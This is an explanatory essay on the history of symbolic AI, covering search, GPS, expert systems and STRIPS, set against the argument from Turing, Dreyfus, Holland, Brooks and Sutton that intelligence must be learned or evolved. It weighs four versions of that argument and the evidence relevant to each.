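# The argument that intelligence cannot be handcrafted, tested against the record of planning programs and expert systems

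## What hand-built AI was

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that take intelligence in people, such as proving theorems, diagnosing illnesses or understanding speech. From the mid-1950s to the 1980s, most AI researchers used an approach called symbolic AI. They studied how people solve a problem, or worked out a method of their own, and wrote the result into a program as explicit, readable symbols, in the form of logical statements, rules and procedures for combining them. These programs are hand-built in that their competence comes mainly from knowledge and procedures that people wrote into them, whereas a learned system gets its competence mainly by adjusting its internal numbers to data or experience.

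AI's founders based their proposal for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, where the field got its name, on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it" (quoted in Luger, 2025, *Current AI*). Critics from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in the 1960s to the computer scientist Richard Sutton in 2019 have doubted that writing such descriptions is a workable way to build intelligence. The dispute depends on what people put into hand-built programs and how much the programs could do with it.

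### Search, and why it explodes

The earliest programs treated problem solving as search. The programmer described the situation as a state (such as the position of the pieces on a board), listed the moves that turned one state into another, and specified a goal. A program with no other guidance had to try every move, then every move that could follow, until it reached the goal.

The trouble is the number of possibilities. If every state allows B moves, there are B^D different sequences of D moves. In a puzzle with ten possible moves at each step, looking six steps ahead means checking 10^6 sequences, which takes one second on a machine that checks a million a second. Looking twelve steps ahead means checking 10^12, which takes the same machine eleven and a half days, and looking eighteen steps ahead takes it about 32,000 years. A computer a thousand times faster could look only three steps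 further in the same time.

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that steers the search towards promising options without guaranteeing the best one. Suppose a heuristic discards seven of the ten moves at each step. Twelve steps now produce 3^12, or 531,441, sequences, which take about half a second to search. The growth is still exponential, though, and searching twenty-four steps takes more than three days. The heuristic might also discard the only good move.

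Luger's example is noughts and crosses. Nine first moves, eight replies, seven moves after that and so on give 9!, or 362,880, paths. Many of these are mirror images or rotations, and merging the equivalent openings and replies reduces the total to 60,480. The program then applies a heuristic, which is to move to the square that leaves it the most lines on which it could still win. The centre lies on four lines, a corner on three and the middle of a side on two, so the program takes the centre without searching the paths that begin with any other opening.

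Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, leading developers of this approach, compared chess programs with grandmasters in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975). The programs sometimes grew search trees of a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred because they know what to ignore. Newell and Simon therefore warned against relying on "the brute force of computers" to make up for a program's lack of knowledge. They thought the way forward was to give programs more knowledge.

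### The General Problem Solver

Much of that knowledge came from watching people. Newell and Simon had written the Logic Theorist with Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation. It proved theorems in symbolic logic using heuristics drawn largely from its designers' introspection. For its successor, the General Problem Solver (GPS), they asked college students to solve logic problems while thinking aloud, then wrote a program to reproduce the students' steps.

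The General Problem Solver's main heuristic was means-ends analysis. The program compared the current situation with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an action that reduced differences of that kind. If the action was not yet possible, making it possible became a new goal, and the procedure started again. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959), in *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer*, illustrated this with a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference is one of distance, and a car changes distance, but the car needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the parent has to tell the shop about the problem, and can do so by telephone.

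GPS applies the same reasoning to three types of goal: transforming one object into another, reducing a particular difference between two objects, and applying a particular operator to an object. Each type of goal can set up the others. In one published example, GPS turns the logical expression "R and (if not-P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R" in three steps.

- Given: R and (if not-P then Q)
- Swap the two sides of "and": (if not-P then Q) and R
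- Rewrite the "if-then" as an "or": (P or Q) and R
- Swap the two sides of "or": (Q or P) and R

GPS made a false start before the rewriting step. It had found an "if-then" where the goal had an "or", and the first rule it tried for that kind of difference worked only on expressions with an "or". To apply the rule, GPS would first have had to change the "if-then" to an "or", which was the change it was trying to make in the first place. It dropped the attempt and tried the next rule on the list.

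For logic problems, the designers of GPS supplied twelve rules, six kinds of difference, a ranking of those differences by importance, and a table showing which rules affect which differences. They thought a program could easily work out the table for itself. GPS was general because this material was separate from the problem-solving method. Given algebraic expressions and trigonometric rules instead, the same method set about proving that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1, using 33 goals and subgoals.

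The generality was real, but only after a person had described the problem in the right terms, which can be the hard part. In their lecture, Newell and Simon gave the famous example of a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off. The task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes. Searching the possible arrangements would take close to forever. Someone who thinks of the colours sees at once that the task is impossible, because the missing corners are the same colour and every domino covers one square of each colour. Newell and Simon said that how a program could find that better description for itself was "largely unexplored territory".

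### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon drew a claim about intelligence in general from GPS and its relatives. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols, which are physical patterns, arranged into larger structures called expressions. The machine also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression can stand for a thing, which means that the system can use the expression to affect the thing or to behave in ways that depend on it. An expression can also stand for a process, which the system can then carry out. Any general-purpose computer comes close to fitting this description.

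Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They used "necessary" to mean that anything with general intelligence, including a human, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and "sufficient" to mean that any such system, if large enough, can be organised to show general intelligence. They presented the hypothesis as an empirical claim that could prove false, and compared it to the germ theory of disease.

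The hypothesis is that some organisation of symbols is enough for intelligence. People often take it to support hand-building, but whether programmers can find that organisation and write it themselves is a separate question, and a machine that acquired its symbols through experience would satisfy the hypothesis just as well. The case for hand-building rested on how well the programs performed, and Newell and Simon's 1975 account of this was mixed. Few programs worked at the level of an expert. Several played games or proved theorems like a competent amateur. Programs that had to see, understand speech or move a robot were nowhere near human ability. One of their two best-known examples of expert performance, Arthur Samuel's draughts program, owed part of its strength to learning, because it adjusted its own scoring of positions through play.

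### From reasoning to knowledge

Newell and Simon called techniques such as means-ends analysis "weak methods", which people use when they know too little about a problem to avoid searching. Newell came to concentrate on the "limitations and inflexibilities" of the early programs, according to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Allen Newell*. Around 1970, much of the field turned from seeking powerful reasoning mechanisms to seeking better ways of representing knowledge, as the historian Thomas Haigh describes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM. A general-purpose reasoner faced so many possible sequences of actions that it would run out of time and memory long before it reached a sensible decision. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook listed "intelligence requires knowledge" among the few firm results of AI's first twenty years.

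DENDRAL set the pattern. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, began it at Stanford in 1965 with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Chemists identify an unknown compound partly by its mass spectrum, a record of the masses of the fragments produced when an instrument breaks up its molecules. Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum (1969), in *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*, defined DENDRAL's task as finding the most plausible molecular structure for a given spectrum. This was still a search, since Lederberg's algorithm generated the possible structures and the program had to narrow them down.

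Narrowing the search with rules taken from specialists was new. The National Library of Medicine's *Computers, Artificial Intelligence, and Expert Systems in Biomedical Research* recounts how Bruce Buchanan and others at Stanford interviewed Lederberg and other specialists at length and turned their rules of judgement into code. One rule looks for two fragments whose masses add up to the mass of the whole molecule plus 28, the mass of a carbon atom joined to an oxygen atom. This pattern is a sign that the molecule is a ketone, because a ketone can break on either side of that pair and each fragment then includes it. Such a rule is useless for logic or chess, but in its own field it cuts the search far more than anything in GPS.

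DENDRAL was the other program that Newell and Simon named as performing at expert level. Its builders did not think interviews were enough. Looking back in *DENDRAL*, Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) described a strategy of using detailed knowledge of the task as a source of heuristics and seeking generality by automating the acquisition of that knowledge.

Feigenbaum drew the bolder conclusion that a few hundred carefully chosen rules are enough to equal the decisions of a high-functioning professional, a view he still holds, according to Haigh. If that is right, a small team can write down an expert's competence and the critics are wrong, at least about narrow fields. But Newell and Simon estimated from research on chess masters that master-level play requires around 50,000 patterns. A chess pattern is not the same unit as a diagnostic rule, so the figures do not directly contradict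 each other, but they suggest that success depended heavily on choosing the right task.

### The parts of an expert system

Programs in DENDRAL's line came to be called expert systems. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, used the term for programs that apply substantial knowledge of specific areas of expertise to solving problems, in an article meant to cool what they saw as unrealistic expectations. The knowledge usually takes the form of production rules, which are if-then statements that the program applies when their conditions hold. An invented one for a heating engineer might read:

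> IF the boiler does not light, and the gas supply is on, and there is no spark at the burner, THEN the igniter is faulty.

A separate component, the inference engine, decides which rules to apply and in what order. It contains nothing about boilers. In a system built for diagnosis, it typically works backwards. It takes a possible conclusion ("the igniter is faulty"), finds a rule that ends in that conclusion, and treats the rule's conditions as new goals. For example, another rule might establish that the gas supply is on if the gas cooker works. If no rule settles a condition, the system asks the user. Luger uses a four-rule system for car repairs to show how this arrangement also produces explanations. A user who asks why the system is asking a question is shown the rule it is working on, and one who asks how it reached a conclusion is shown the chain of rules behind it. Because the engine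 is independent of the subject, it can be reused. Feigenbaum's group took the engine out of MYCIN, their program for diagnosing blood infections, and offered it as an empty shell for other people's rules.

The knowledge engineer's job was to fill the shell with rules. Haigh describes how the engineer interviewed experts, drafted candidate rules, ran them on test cases, traced each mistake to the rules that caused it, and asked the expert what should change. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) called this work an art and counted acquiring the knowledge among its important technical problems. That step was slow and costly, a problem later known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

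The boiler rule also shows how such a system goes wrong. If a blown fuse prevents the spark, all three conditions still hold, and the system wrongly reports that the igniter is faulty. The knowledge engineer can add a condition about the fuse, but only after somebody has thought of it. This is usually called brittleness, meaning abrupt failure on cases just outside those the designers foresaw.

### What a learned system does instead

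Suppose the heating firm has records of 10,000 past repairs, each listing the symptoms and the part that turned out to be at fault. These are the training data. A learned system starts from a formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. A very simple formula for the igniter would be

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

where each x is 1 if a certain symptom is present and 0 if it is absent, and the w's are the parameters. The score should come out near 1 when the igniter is to blame and near 0 when it is not. Say that all three parameters start at 0.1. For a repair with all three symptoms and a faulty igniter the score is 0.3, and the error, measured as the square of the shortfall, is 0.7², or 0.49. Raising each parameter by 0.1 lifts the score to 0.6 and cuts the error to 0.16. Training consists of a very large number of such adjustments, usually much smaller ones, made across all the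 records until the total error stops falling. Nobody chooses the final values. A neural network works on the same principle with many such sums arranged in layers, the results of one layer feeding the next.

People still decide which symptoms to record, what form the formula takes and how to measure error, and the assumptions they fix in advance are the system's built-in structure. Like the expert system, a learned system may well blame the igniter when a fuse has blown, if its records contain no such case. It then needs more records, whereas the expert system needs someone to work out a better rule. But a user who wants to know why the learned system reached its diagnosis can't read the reason from three numbers, let alone millions.

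Machine learning of this and other kinds existed throughout the period. Samuel's draughts program dates from the 1950s, as does the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early neural network. Some learning methods produced symbolic results. In Luger's example, a method called ID3 takes records of 14 past credit applicants and builds a tree of questions for judging new ones. The tree starts with income, because income best separates good risks from bad, and leaves out collateral, which turns out to make no difference.

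Neural networks, by contrast, almost disappeared from the teaching of AI. Haigh notes that Patrick Winston's 1977 textbook, the most widely adopted of the early ones, never mentioned them, although Winston specialised in machine learning and computer vision. Rich gave them two sentences. She wrote that there had been many attempts to build learning programs from random networks, but "none of them have met with any degree of success", so her book would not discuss them further. This was a harsh but not unusual judgement of the results to date, and it gave students a reason not to try. Research on networks continued in the 1980s under other names, such as pattern recognition, while AI courses taught symbols and rules. Haigh, who studied AI at Manchester in the early 1990s, recalls that students there still practised mainly symbolic methods and expert systems.

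## The argument that intelligence has to be evolved or learned

The argument that intelligence cannot be written by hand predates most of the programs that tried to do so. Alan Turing made an early version in 1950, six years before the Dartmouth workshop, and Hubert Dreyfus, John Holland, Rodney Brooks and Richard Sutton made later versions over the next seventy years. Their objections differed, though people often cite them together, and Brooks designed his own machines by hand.

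### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, asked what it would take to program a computer to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He guessed that 10⁹ binary digits of storage would be enough, about half the capacity of the Encyclopaedia Britannica. He wrote roughly a thousand digits of program a day himself, so he reckoned that sixty people might do the job in fifty years:

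60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits

That estimate assumes no days off and no discarded work. Turing wanted a quicker method because of the labour involved, but he did not suggest that the sixty workers would fail.

The quicker method was to write a program for a child's mind and then educate it. Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and so would be easy to program. He did not expect the first child machine to be good, so the experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to the structure as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. This process ought to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who traced the cause of a weakness could probably think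 of a change to cure it.

Turing thought that rewards and punishments alone would not be enough to teach the machine, because each one gives the pupil very little information. He pictured a child who has to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess. He wanted the teacher to be able to give instructions in a symbolic language too, and even considered building a complete system of logical inference into the child machine. His proposal therefore leaves room for a good deal of symbolic AI, while sparing the programmer from writing down what an adult knows.

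Turing also considered the objection that people differ from machines because no set of rules covers what a person should do in every circumstance. He agreed that nobody can write such a set. Rules to stop at a red light and go at a green one, for example, do not cover the case where a fault lights both. But he rejected the conclusion, because a person without a complete set of "rules of conduct" may still obey "laws of behaviour", the laws of nature that govern a body, and so may a machine.

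### Dreyfus on rules and skill

Hubert Dreyfus made the trouble with rules into a general attack on symbolic AI. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, asked why researchers stayed so confident when their results were poor. His answer was that they took four assumptions for granted:

- The biological assumption is that the brain processes information in discrete steps, with neurons or something similar acting as on/off switches.
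- The psychological assumption is that the mind works by applying formal rules to bits of information.
- The epistemological assumption is that people can express everything they understand in logical relations.
- The ontological assumption is that the world consists of facts that are independent of one another and of any situation.

Dreyfus disputed the picture of neurons as switches by citing the mathematician John von Neumann, who suspected by 1956 that nerves convey information partly through how often they fire, which is a continuous quantity. Dreyfus added that even a digital brain would provide little support for symbolic AI, because it might be a network of randomly connected neurons without the kind of program that Newell and Simon were writing.

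Dreyfus's main point about the mind was that a process can fit a set of rules without following them. Planets, for example, stay in their orbits without solving differential equations. Newell and Simon had compared their program's steps with what people said while thinking aloud, and reported that the program explained one subject's behaviour with five exceptions. Dreyfus thought this far too little to support general laws of thought, because it covered only one person working on a kind of problem that people can talk through, and the program matched only after ad hoc adjustments.

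Even if neurons are not switches and nobody thinks by following rules, an engineer might still write rules that produce the same behaviour. Hand-building depends much more on the assumptions about knowledge and the world, and Dreyfus objected that these lead to a regress. Which facts matter depends on the situation, so a program needs a rule for picking them out, then another rule for telling when that one applies, and so on.

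Hubert Dreyfus later developed a positive account of skill with his brother Stuart. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* describes learners who begin with facts and rules and end up responding directly to the situation, because the results of many past situations have changed the connections between their neurons. A learner driver might change gear at the speed the instructor named, while an experienced driver responds to the engine and the hill. If the brothers are right, a knowledge engineer who presses an expert for rules may get the ones the expert learned as a beginner and no longer uses.

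Dreyfus also argued that theories of rule-governed intelligence wrongly leave out the body. Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at MIT, dismissed this criticism in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He wrote that deciding whether a mechanical arm can move fast enough to intercept a ball is a routine technical problem, and that the philosophers Dreyfus cited could not be relevant to it. This is a fair point about the arm's speed, but an engineer can work out how fast the arm must move without being able to write down how to catch.

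In 1972 Dreyfus did not recommend learning as the alternative to hand-written rules. In a 1966 survey, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had placed his hopes in learning programs and artificial evolution. Dreyfus read this as a sign of stagnation, because Solomonoff admitted that existing programs could improve themselves only in "quite limited" ways. Dreyfus also concluded that the biological evidence, so far as it was relevant, counted against getting intelligence from digital computers at all. That conclusion has held up much less well than his objection to hand-written rules, because modern learned systems run on digital computers.

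### Holland on brittleness

John Holland of the University of Michigan did not object to rules as such. He is best known for the genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. It starts with a population of random candidate solutions, scores each one, copies the better ones more often, and produces new candidates by recombining parts of the old ones and changing some parts at random, then repeats the cycle. Forrest and Mitchell (2016), in *Adaptive Computation*, explain that the algorithm was an offshoot of a larger theory, in which organisms, markets and minds must cope with "perpetual novelty" and never reach a final, best state.

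Holland designed the classifier system for such conditions. It consists of if-then rules, like those of an expert system, that compete to act. Rules that lead to a reward grow stronger and pass some of their gains back to the earlier rules that enabled them to act. A genetic algorithm selects and recombines rules to make new ones. Holland and his co-authors wrote in 1986 that this made it possible to learn without the "brittleness" of most expert systems (quoted in Bull and Kovacs, *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*).

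A classifier system might begin with the heating engineer's bad rule that a boiler with gas and no spark has a faulty igniter. The rule loses strength each time a repairer follows it and replaces a working igniter. If recombination then produces a version that also checks the fuse, that version gains strength whenever it proves right, so nobody has to think of the fuse in advance. However, the system needs some way to detect a blown fuse, and several customers will have paid for unnecessary igniters by the time the rule improves.

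Holland treated that drawback as unavoidable. He compared an adaptive system to a gambler facing a slot machine with two arms and unknown odds, who can find out which arm is better only by pulling both. He argued that the best strategy is to pull the arm that looks better a number of times that grows slightly faster than exponentially, but never to stop pulling the other entirely.

Booker, Goldberg and Holland (1989), in *Classifier Systems and Genetic Algorithms*, made the general argument that robots in realistic environments, like ecologies and immune systems, must learn or adapt because they face continual change and nobody outside can correct them quickly enough. They added that experience can guide action only if the world contains relevant regularities. Without such regularities, learning has no advantage over writing rules by hand.

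Classifier systems have been used to play poker and control gas pipelines, but Forrest and Mitchell note that other methods of learning from reward are now more popular, and that researchers still dispute how far Holland's principles govern real adaptive systems. Holland's diagnosis of brittleness in expert systems holds even if another method proves better than classifier systems.

### Evolutionary time and Moravec's paradox

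In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks argued from how long different abilities took to evolve. He dated single-celled life to about 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates to 550 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million years ago, and writing to less than 5,000 years ago. By those dates, 84 per cent of the history of life had passed before vertebrates appeared, and writing has existed for less than one part in 700,000 of it. Brooks inferred that language, reasoning and expert knowledge are "rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". He thought the hard part was moving about in a changing world and sensing it well enough to survive, which symbolic AI had mostly left for later.

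The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it had proved comparatively easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection had refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without effort or awareness, whereas abstract thought is recent and people are not very good at it. This makes seeing and moving hard to build by hand, because people can hardly write down a procedure that they carry out without noticing.

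The time an ability took to evolve is nevertheless a poor measure of how hard it is to engineer. No animal has evolved wheels, which are easy to make. Brooks himself considered another reading of the same dates, in which progress was rapid once symbols existed, so symbols may have been the key invention and AI researchers can skip the slow early stages. He rejected this because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than robots built on direct links between sensing and action. That is evidence about robots in 1990, and the dates alone do not favour either reading.

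Brooks's argument did not lead him to learning either. His robots ran on layers of simple behaviours that he and his colleagues designed, and he credited "careful design" for the useful results. He listed the automatic construction of such behaviours as an unsolved problem. He argued that work on perception and movement should come before work on reasoning, and a designer could accept that and continue building by hand.

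Moravec also pointed to a lack of computing power. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* he estimated that the personal computers of 1999 matched the nervous system of an insect and were a million times too weak to do the work of a human brain. Computing power for a given price had doubled about every year in the 1990s. A millionfold increase takes about twenty doublings, and he expected the gap to close in two or three decades. If he was right, some early failures were due more to weak computers than to the method, and the question becomes which methods gain most as computers improve.

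### The bitter lesson

That is the subject of Richard Sutton's short essay. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that general methods which make use of growing compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system, end up the most effective by a large margin. He based this on four historical observations:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs.
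2. This always helps in the short term, and it is satisfying to the researcher.
3. In the long run it reaches a plateau and even holds back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Sutton's argument depends mostly on the observation about the plateau. Suppose that a program with hand-written knowledge starts 20 points ahead on some test and gains 5 points with each doubling of compute, while a general method gains 10. The general method draws level after 20 / (10 − 5) = 4 doublings, or eight years if compute doubles every two years. If both gained 10 points per doubling, the hand-written knowledge would keep its lead forever. Sutton's conclusion therefore requires both cheaper computing and that built-in knowledge reduce what a program gains from more compute. He gave two reasons to expect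 such a reduction. Human knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it less able to exploit computation, and researchers who spend time on one approach have less time for the other.

Sutton's evidence was the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. These are important cases, but he chose them himself, and he set no time limit on "eventually". A hand-built system that still leads after twenty years might be a counterexample, or the breakthrough that would overtake it might not have arrived yet.

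Sutton's lesson supports search as well as learning. He noted that learning played no big role in the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Search had been the core of symbolic AI from the beginning, so he was not condemning everything its founders did, but he contradicted Newell and Simon's warning against relying on brute force to make up for missing knowledge.

Sutton's second lesson was that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He told researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, other agents or symmetries, because these belong to an outside world whose complexity is endless. He argued that designers should build in only the "meta-methods" that can discover such things.

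His own example from vision does not fit this advice well. He wrote that modern networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariance. Convolution means applying the same small detector at every position in an image, so a network that can recognise an ear in one corner can recognise it in another. This builds in both an assumption about space and a symmetry. Perhaps the lesson is to build in a few very general assumptions, but then somebody has to judge which ones are general enough. Brooks disputed the essay within a week, and Sutton has since questioned whether language models fit it.

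### One argument, four conclusions

Put together, the critics' case runs roughly as follows:

1. The only general intelligence known before AI arose through evolution, followed by learning in each individual's lifetime.
2. Much of what intelligent creatures know is skill that they cannot state as rules.
3. The world keeps producing situations that no list of rules foresaw.
4. Writing and correcting rules takes skilled labour, which stays expensive while computation gets cheaper.
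5. Learning and search can turn computation and experience into competence without anyone stating the rules.
6. Therefore intelligence has to be evolved or learned.

None of the critics defended every step of the argument. Turing relied on the amount of labour that handcrafting would take, Dreyfus on skills that people cannot put into words, Holland on novelty, and Sutton on cheap computation and the complexity of the world. The claim that intelligence "has to be" evolved or learned can therefore mean at least four things, and different evidence is relevant to each.

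| Conclusion | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossibility: nobody can build general intelligence by hand | An argument that some part of intelligence has no description people could find and write (repeated failure is only suggestive) | One hand-built system with broad competence |
| Cost: hand-building could work but takes too much labour | Rule bases that need more and more work to extend or keep correct, until their owners give up | A hand-built system that grows and still repays its upkeep for years |
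| Compute: hand-building loses to learning as compute grows | An early lead for hand-built systems that shrinks and then reverses on the same task | A lead that survives large increases in compute, or a mixed system that stays ahead of purely learned ones |
| Adaptation: hand-built systems cannot adjust to change | A change in conditions that defeats a hand-built system until people rewrite it, while a learned system recovers through experience | A hand-built system that copes with the change, or a learned one that fails as badly |

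Taken strictly, the claim that handcrafting is impossible is false for anything a learned system can do. A trained network is a finite list of numbers and a short program for using them, so in principle a person could have typed it in. A network with a billion parameters of sixteen binary digits each, which is small by current standards, would take Turing's sixty workers about 730 years if each typed a thousand digits a day. They would also have to know which numbers to type. A defender of the claim must therefore mean that no group of people could find the right description of such a system without a learning process. In practice, that is hard to tell apart from an extreme version of the claim that handcrafting takes too much work.

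Evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence for another. If a company abandons its rule base because the engineers cost too much, that is little evidence about whether better-funded engineers could have succeeded. If a learned program beats a hand-built one at a game whose rules never change, the game hasn't tested their ability to adapt. A hand-built system can also be cheap and useful in a narrow field for decades even though it would fail immediately outside it.

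### From origin to method

The first step of the argument, that intelligence arose through evolution and learning, does not show that it has to arise that way again. Wings evolved, yet people designed aircraft, and the designs that worked had fixed wings and separate propellers. Aircraft designers had a fairly compact theory of lift and drag, which they could test on models in wind tunnels. The comparison supports building intelligence by hand only if intelligence has a compact theory too. Sutton in effect denies that it does when he claims that the contents of minds are endlessly complex. That claim could be true however minds originated, and it supports the argument's conclusion much better than their origin does.

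Newell and Simon had a similar reply, because their physical symbol system hypothesis does not depend on whether an intelligent system evolved or came about some other way. In a passage that Dreyfus quotes, they assumed no similarity between the "hardware" of brains and computers except that both manipulate symbols and can carry out similar elementary processes. Defenders of the hypothesis can also point out that people do not acquire most of their expert knowledge by trial and error. Chemists, for example, learn from textbooks written by other chemists. If people can use explicit symbols to pass knowledge to each other, perhaps they can pass it to a machine the same way.

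This is a good reply to any claim that knowledge has to be learned from scratch. But the chemistry student who opens the textbook can already see, handle glassware and follow ordinary language, and nobody wrote those abilities down. Turing's proposal fits the facts better on this point because it combines a learner with a teacher who can tell it things.

Evolution also counts against the idea that a learner should start blank. In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals owe much of their behaviour to brain structure they are born with. A colt can walk within hours of birth, which leaves little time for learning. Zador also pointed out that the genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. It has about 3 × 10⁹ letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits in all. A human brain has around 10¹¹ neurons with a thousand or more connections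 each, so it has at least 10¹⁴ connections. Recording which neuron each connection leads to takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is a little over 10¹¹. The full list would need some 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome must instead contain compact rules for growing a brain that is ready to learn certain things quickly.

Zador's argument counts against Turing's hope that a child's brain is like a notebook with little mechanism in it. It only partly supports those who want to build intelligence by hand, because natural selection produced the innate structure through a very long series of trials, and whether designers can match that structure by thinking about it is still an open question.

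A small experiment shows how much such structure can matter. In *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, Miconi (2023) gave a network of 70 artificial neurons a rule for changing its own connections in response to reward. In each of the very simple tasks, the network received two signals in turn, each with two possible values, and had to give one of two answers. Miconi used 14 of these tasks to evolve the network's initial connections and how readily each could change, withholding the task of judging whether the two signals were the same and the version with the answers reversed. Before evolution, the network learned little of the same-or-different task in a "lifetime" of 400 trials. After 1,000 generations, it could learn the task from rewards alone.

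The learning rule was the same before and after, so the difference came from the evolved structure. But with 500 variants in each generation and 400 trials for each variant, evolution took 200 million trials to produce a network that could learn in 400 trials. Miconi also chose the learning rule, the range of tasks and the measure of success by hand.

### Searching for the learner

The computer scientist Jeff Clune took the argument furthest. Most machine learning researchers still design the network's architecture and learning algorithm themselves, and choose the problems it trains on. In *AI-GAs* (2019), short for AI-generating algorithms, Clune called this the manual path to AI, in which researchers try to discover the components of intelligence one by one and hope to fit them together later. He expected learned components to replace hand-designed ones, as learned image features already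 had in computer vision. He proposed automating the search for architectures, the search for learning algorithms, and the creation of training environments.

Clune's proposal applies Sutton's lesson to learned systems themselves. It also extends Turing's plan of trying one child machine after another, with a program doing most of the experimenter's work. Natural selection shows that a search with no understanding of intelligence can produce it, so Clune's path is possible in principle. But nobody knows how much computation it would take to repeat the relevant parts of evolution, or how many shortcuts are available, so the search may not be practical. Clune accepted that the manual path might produce intelligence first. People would still have to write the outermost search and decide what counts as success, but that is far less to write than an adult's knowledge, and it's hard to see how they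 could handcraft any less.

Erden and Faltings (2025) use evolutionary theory to criticise today's neural networks in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*. They compare these networks to the view of evolution that dominated twentieth-century biology, which explained how selection changes gene frequencies in a population but explained little about how genes build bodies. Developmental biology has since filled in much of that gap. Some genes regulate others, so a small change can redeploy a whole existing structure. In one experiment on fruit flies, changing the pathways that control eye development produced eye-like structures on the wings.

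Erden and Faltings argue that neural networks have no counterpart to this. Training starts with a large supply of random connections and strengthens the useful ones, much as selection would, but it cannot generate new variation on top of what the network has already learned. New training disturbs the whole network and destroys old knowledge, a problem usually called catastrophic forgetting. Developers can mix old examples into the new training, but the store of examples keeps growing. Erden and Faltings also object that people cannot read a network's internal structure or easily connect it to established methods such as logic and planning. They want learned systems with separate, reusable parts, not a return to hand-written knowledge. Their article argues from analogy and reports no experiments, so the case for their remedy is much weaker than the case that forgetting is a real problem.

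If they are right about forgetting, the adaptation claim cannot rest on a simple contrast between rigid hand-built systems and flexible learned ones. In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, a longer version of the argument, Erden (2025) grants that a language model can adjust to a new task from the text it is given, but does not count this as learning because the model's parameters stay the same. Holland wanted a system that kept adjusting to new conditions without losing what it had learned. A network does not do that by itself once its training ends, so people have to update it, as they do an expert system.

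## Shakey and the robots built against planning

A team at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California developed the robot Shakey between 1966 and 1972, with money from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency. According to the Computer History Museum, it was the first mobile robot to reason about its actions. Shakey was a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with a television camera, a range-finder and wire feelers that detected bumps. A large computer controlled it by radio. The robot was named for the way its camera shook when it moved.

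Shakey was a harder test of hand-built AI than the General Problem Solver had faced. Every move in a logic puzzle has exactly the effect that the program expects, but a robot's wheels slip and people leave things in its way. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson wrote STRIPS, the planner at the core of Shakey's software. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a described starting state to a goal.

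### How STRIPS made a plan

STRIPS worked on a list of facts about the rooms, the boxes and the robot. Its designers described each action by its preconditions (facts that must hold before the robot can act), its deletions (facts that stop being true) and its additions (facts that become true). These two actions come, slightly simplified, from Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*:

| Action | Preconditions | Deletions | Additions |
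|---|---|---|---|
| Go through a door from room X to room Y | The robot is in X; the door joins X and Y | The robot is in X | The robot is in Y |
| Push a box through a door from room X to room Y | The robot is in X; the box is in X; the door joins X and Y | The robot is in X; the box is in X | The robot is in Y; the box is in Y |

Suppose that the robot is in room 1, the box is in room 2, a door joins the rooms, and the goal is to have the box in room 1. STRIPS reasons backwards from the goal:

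1. The box is not in room 1, but pushing it through the door from room 2 would add that fact.
2. To push the box, the robot must be in room 2. It is not there, but going through the door would add that fact.
3. The robot is in room 1 and the door joins the rooms, so it can go through.

STRIPS then applies the two actions to its list. Going through the door replaces "the robot is in room 1" with "the robot is in room 2". Pushing the box deletes the facts that the robot and the box are in room 2, and adds that both are in room 1. The goal now holds, so the plan is complete.

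STRIPS used the General Problem Solver's means-ends analysis without the hand-made table of differences. It tried to prove the goal from its facts and, where the proof stopped, searched for an action whose added facts would let the proof continue.

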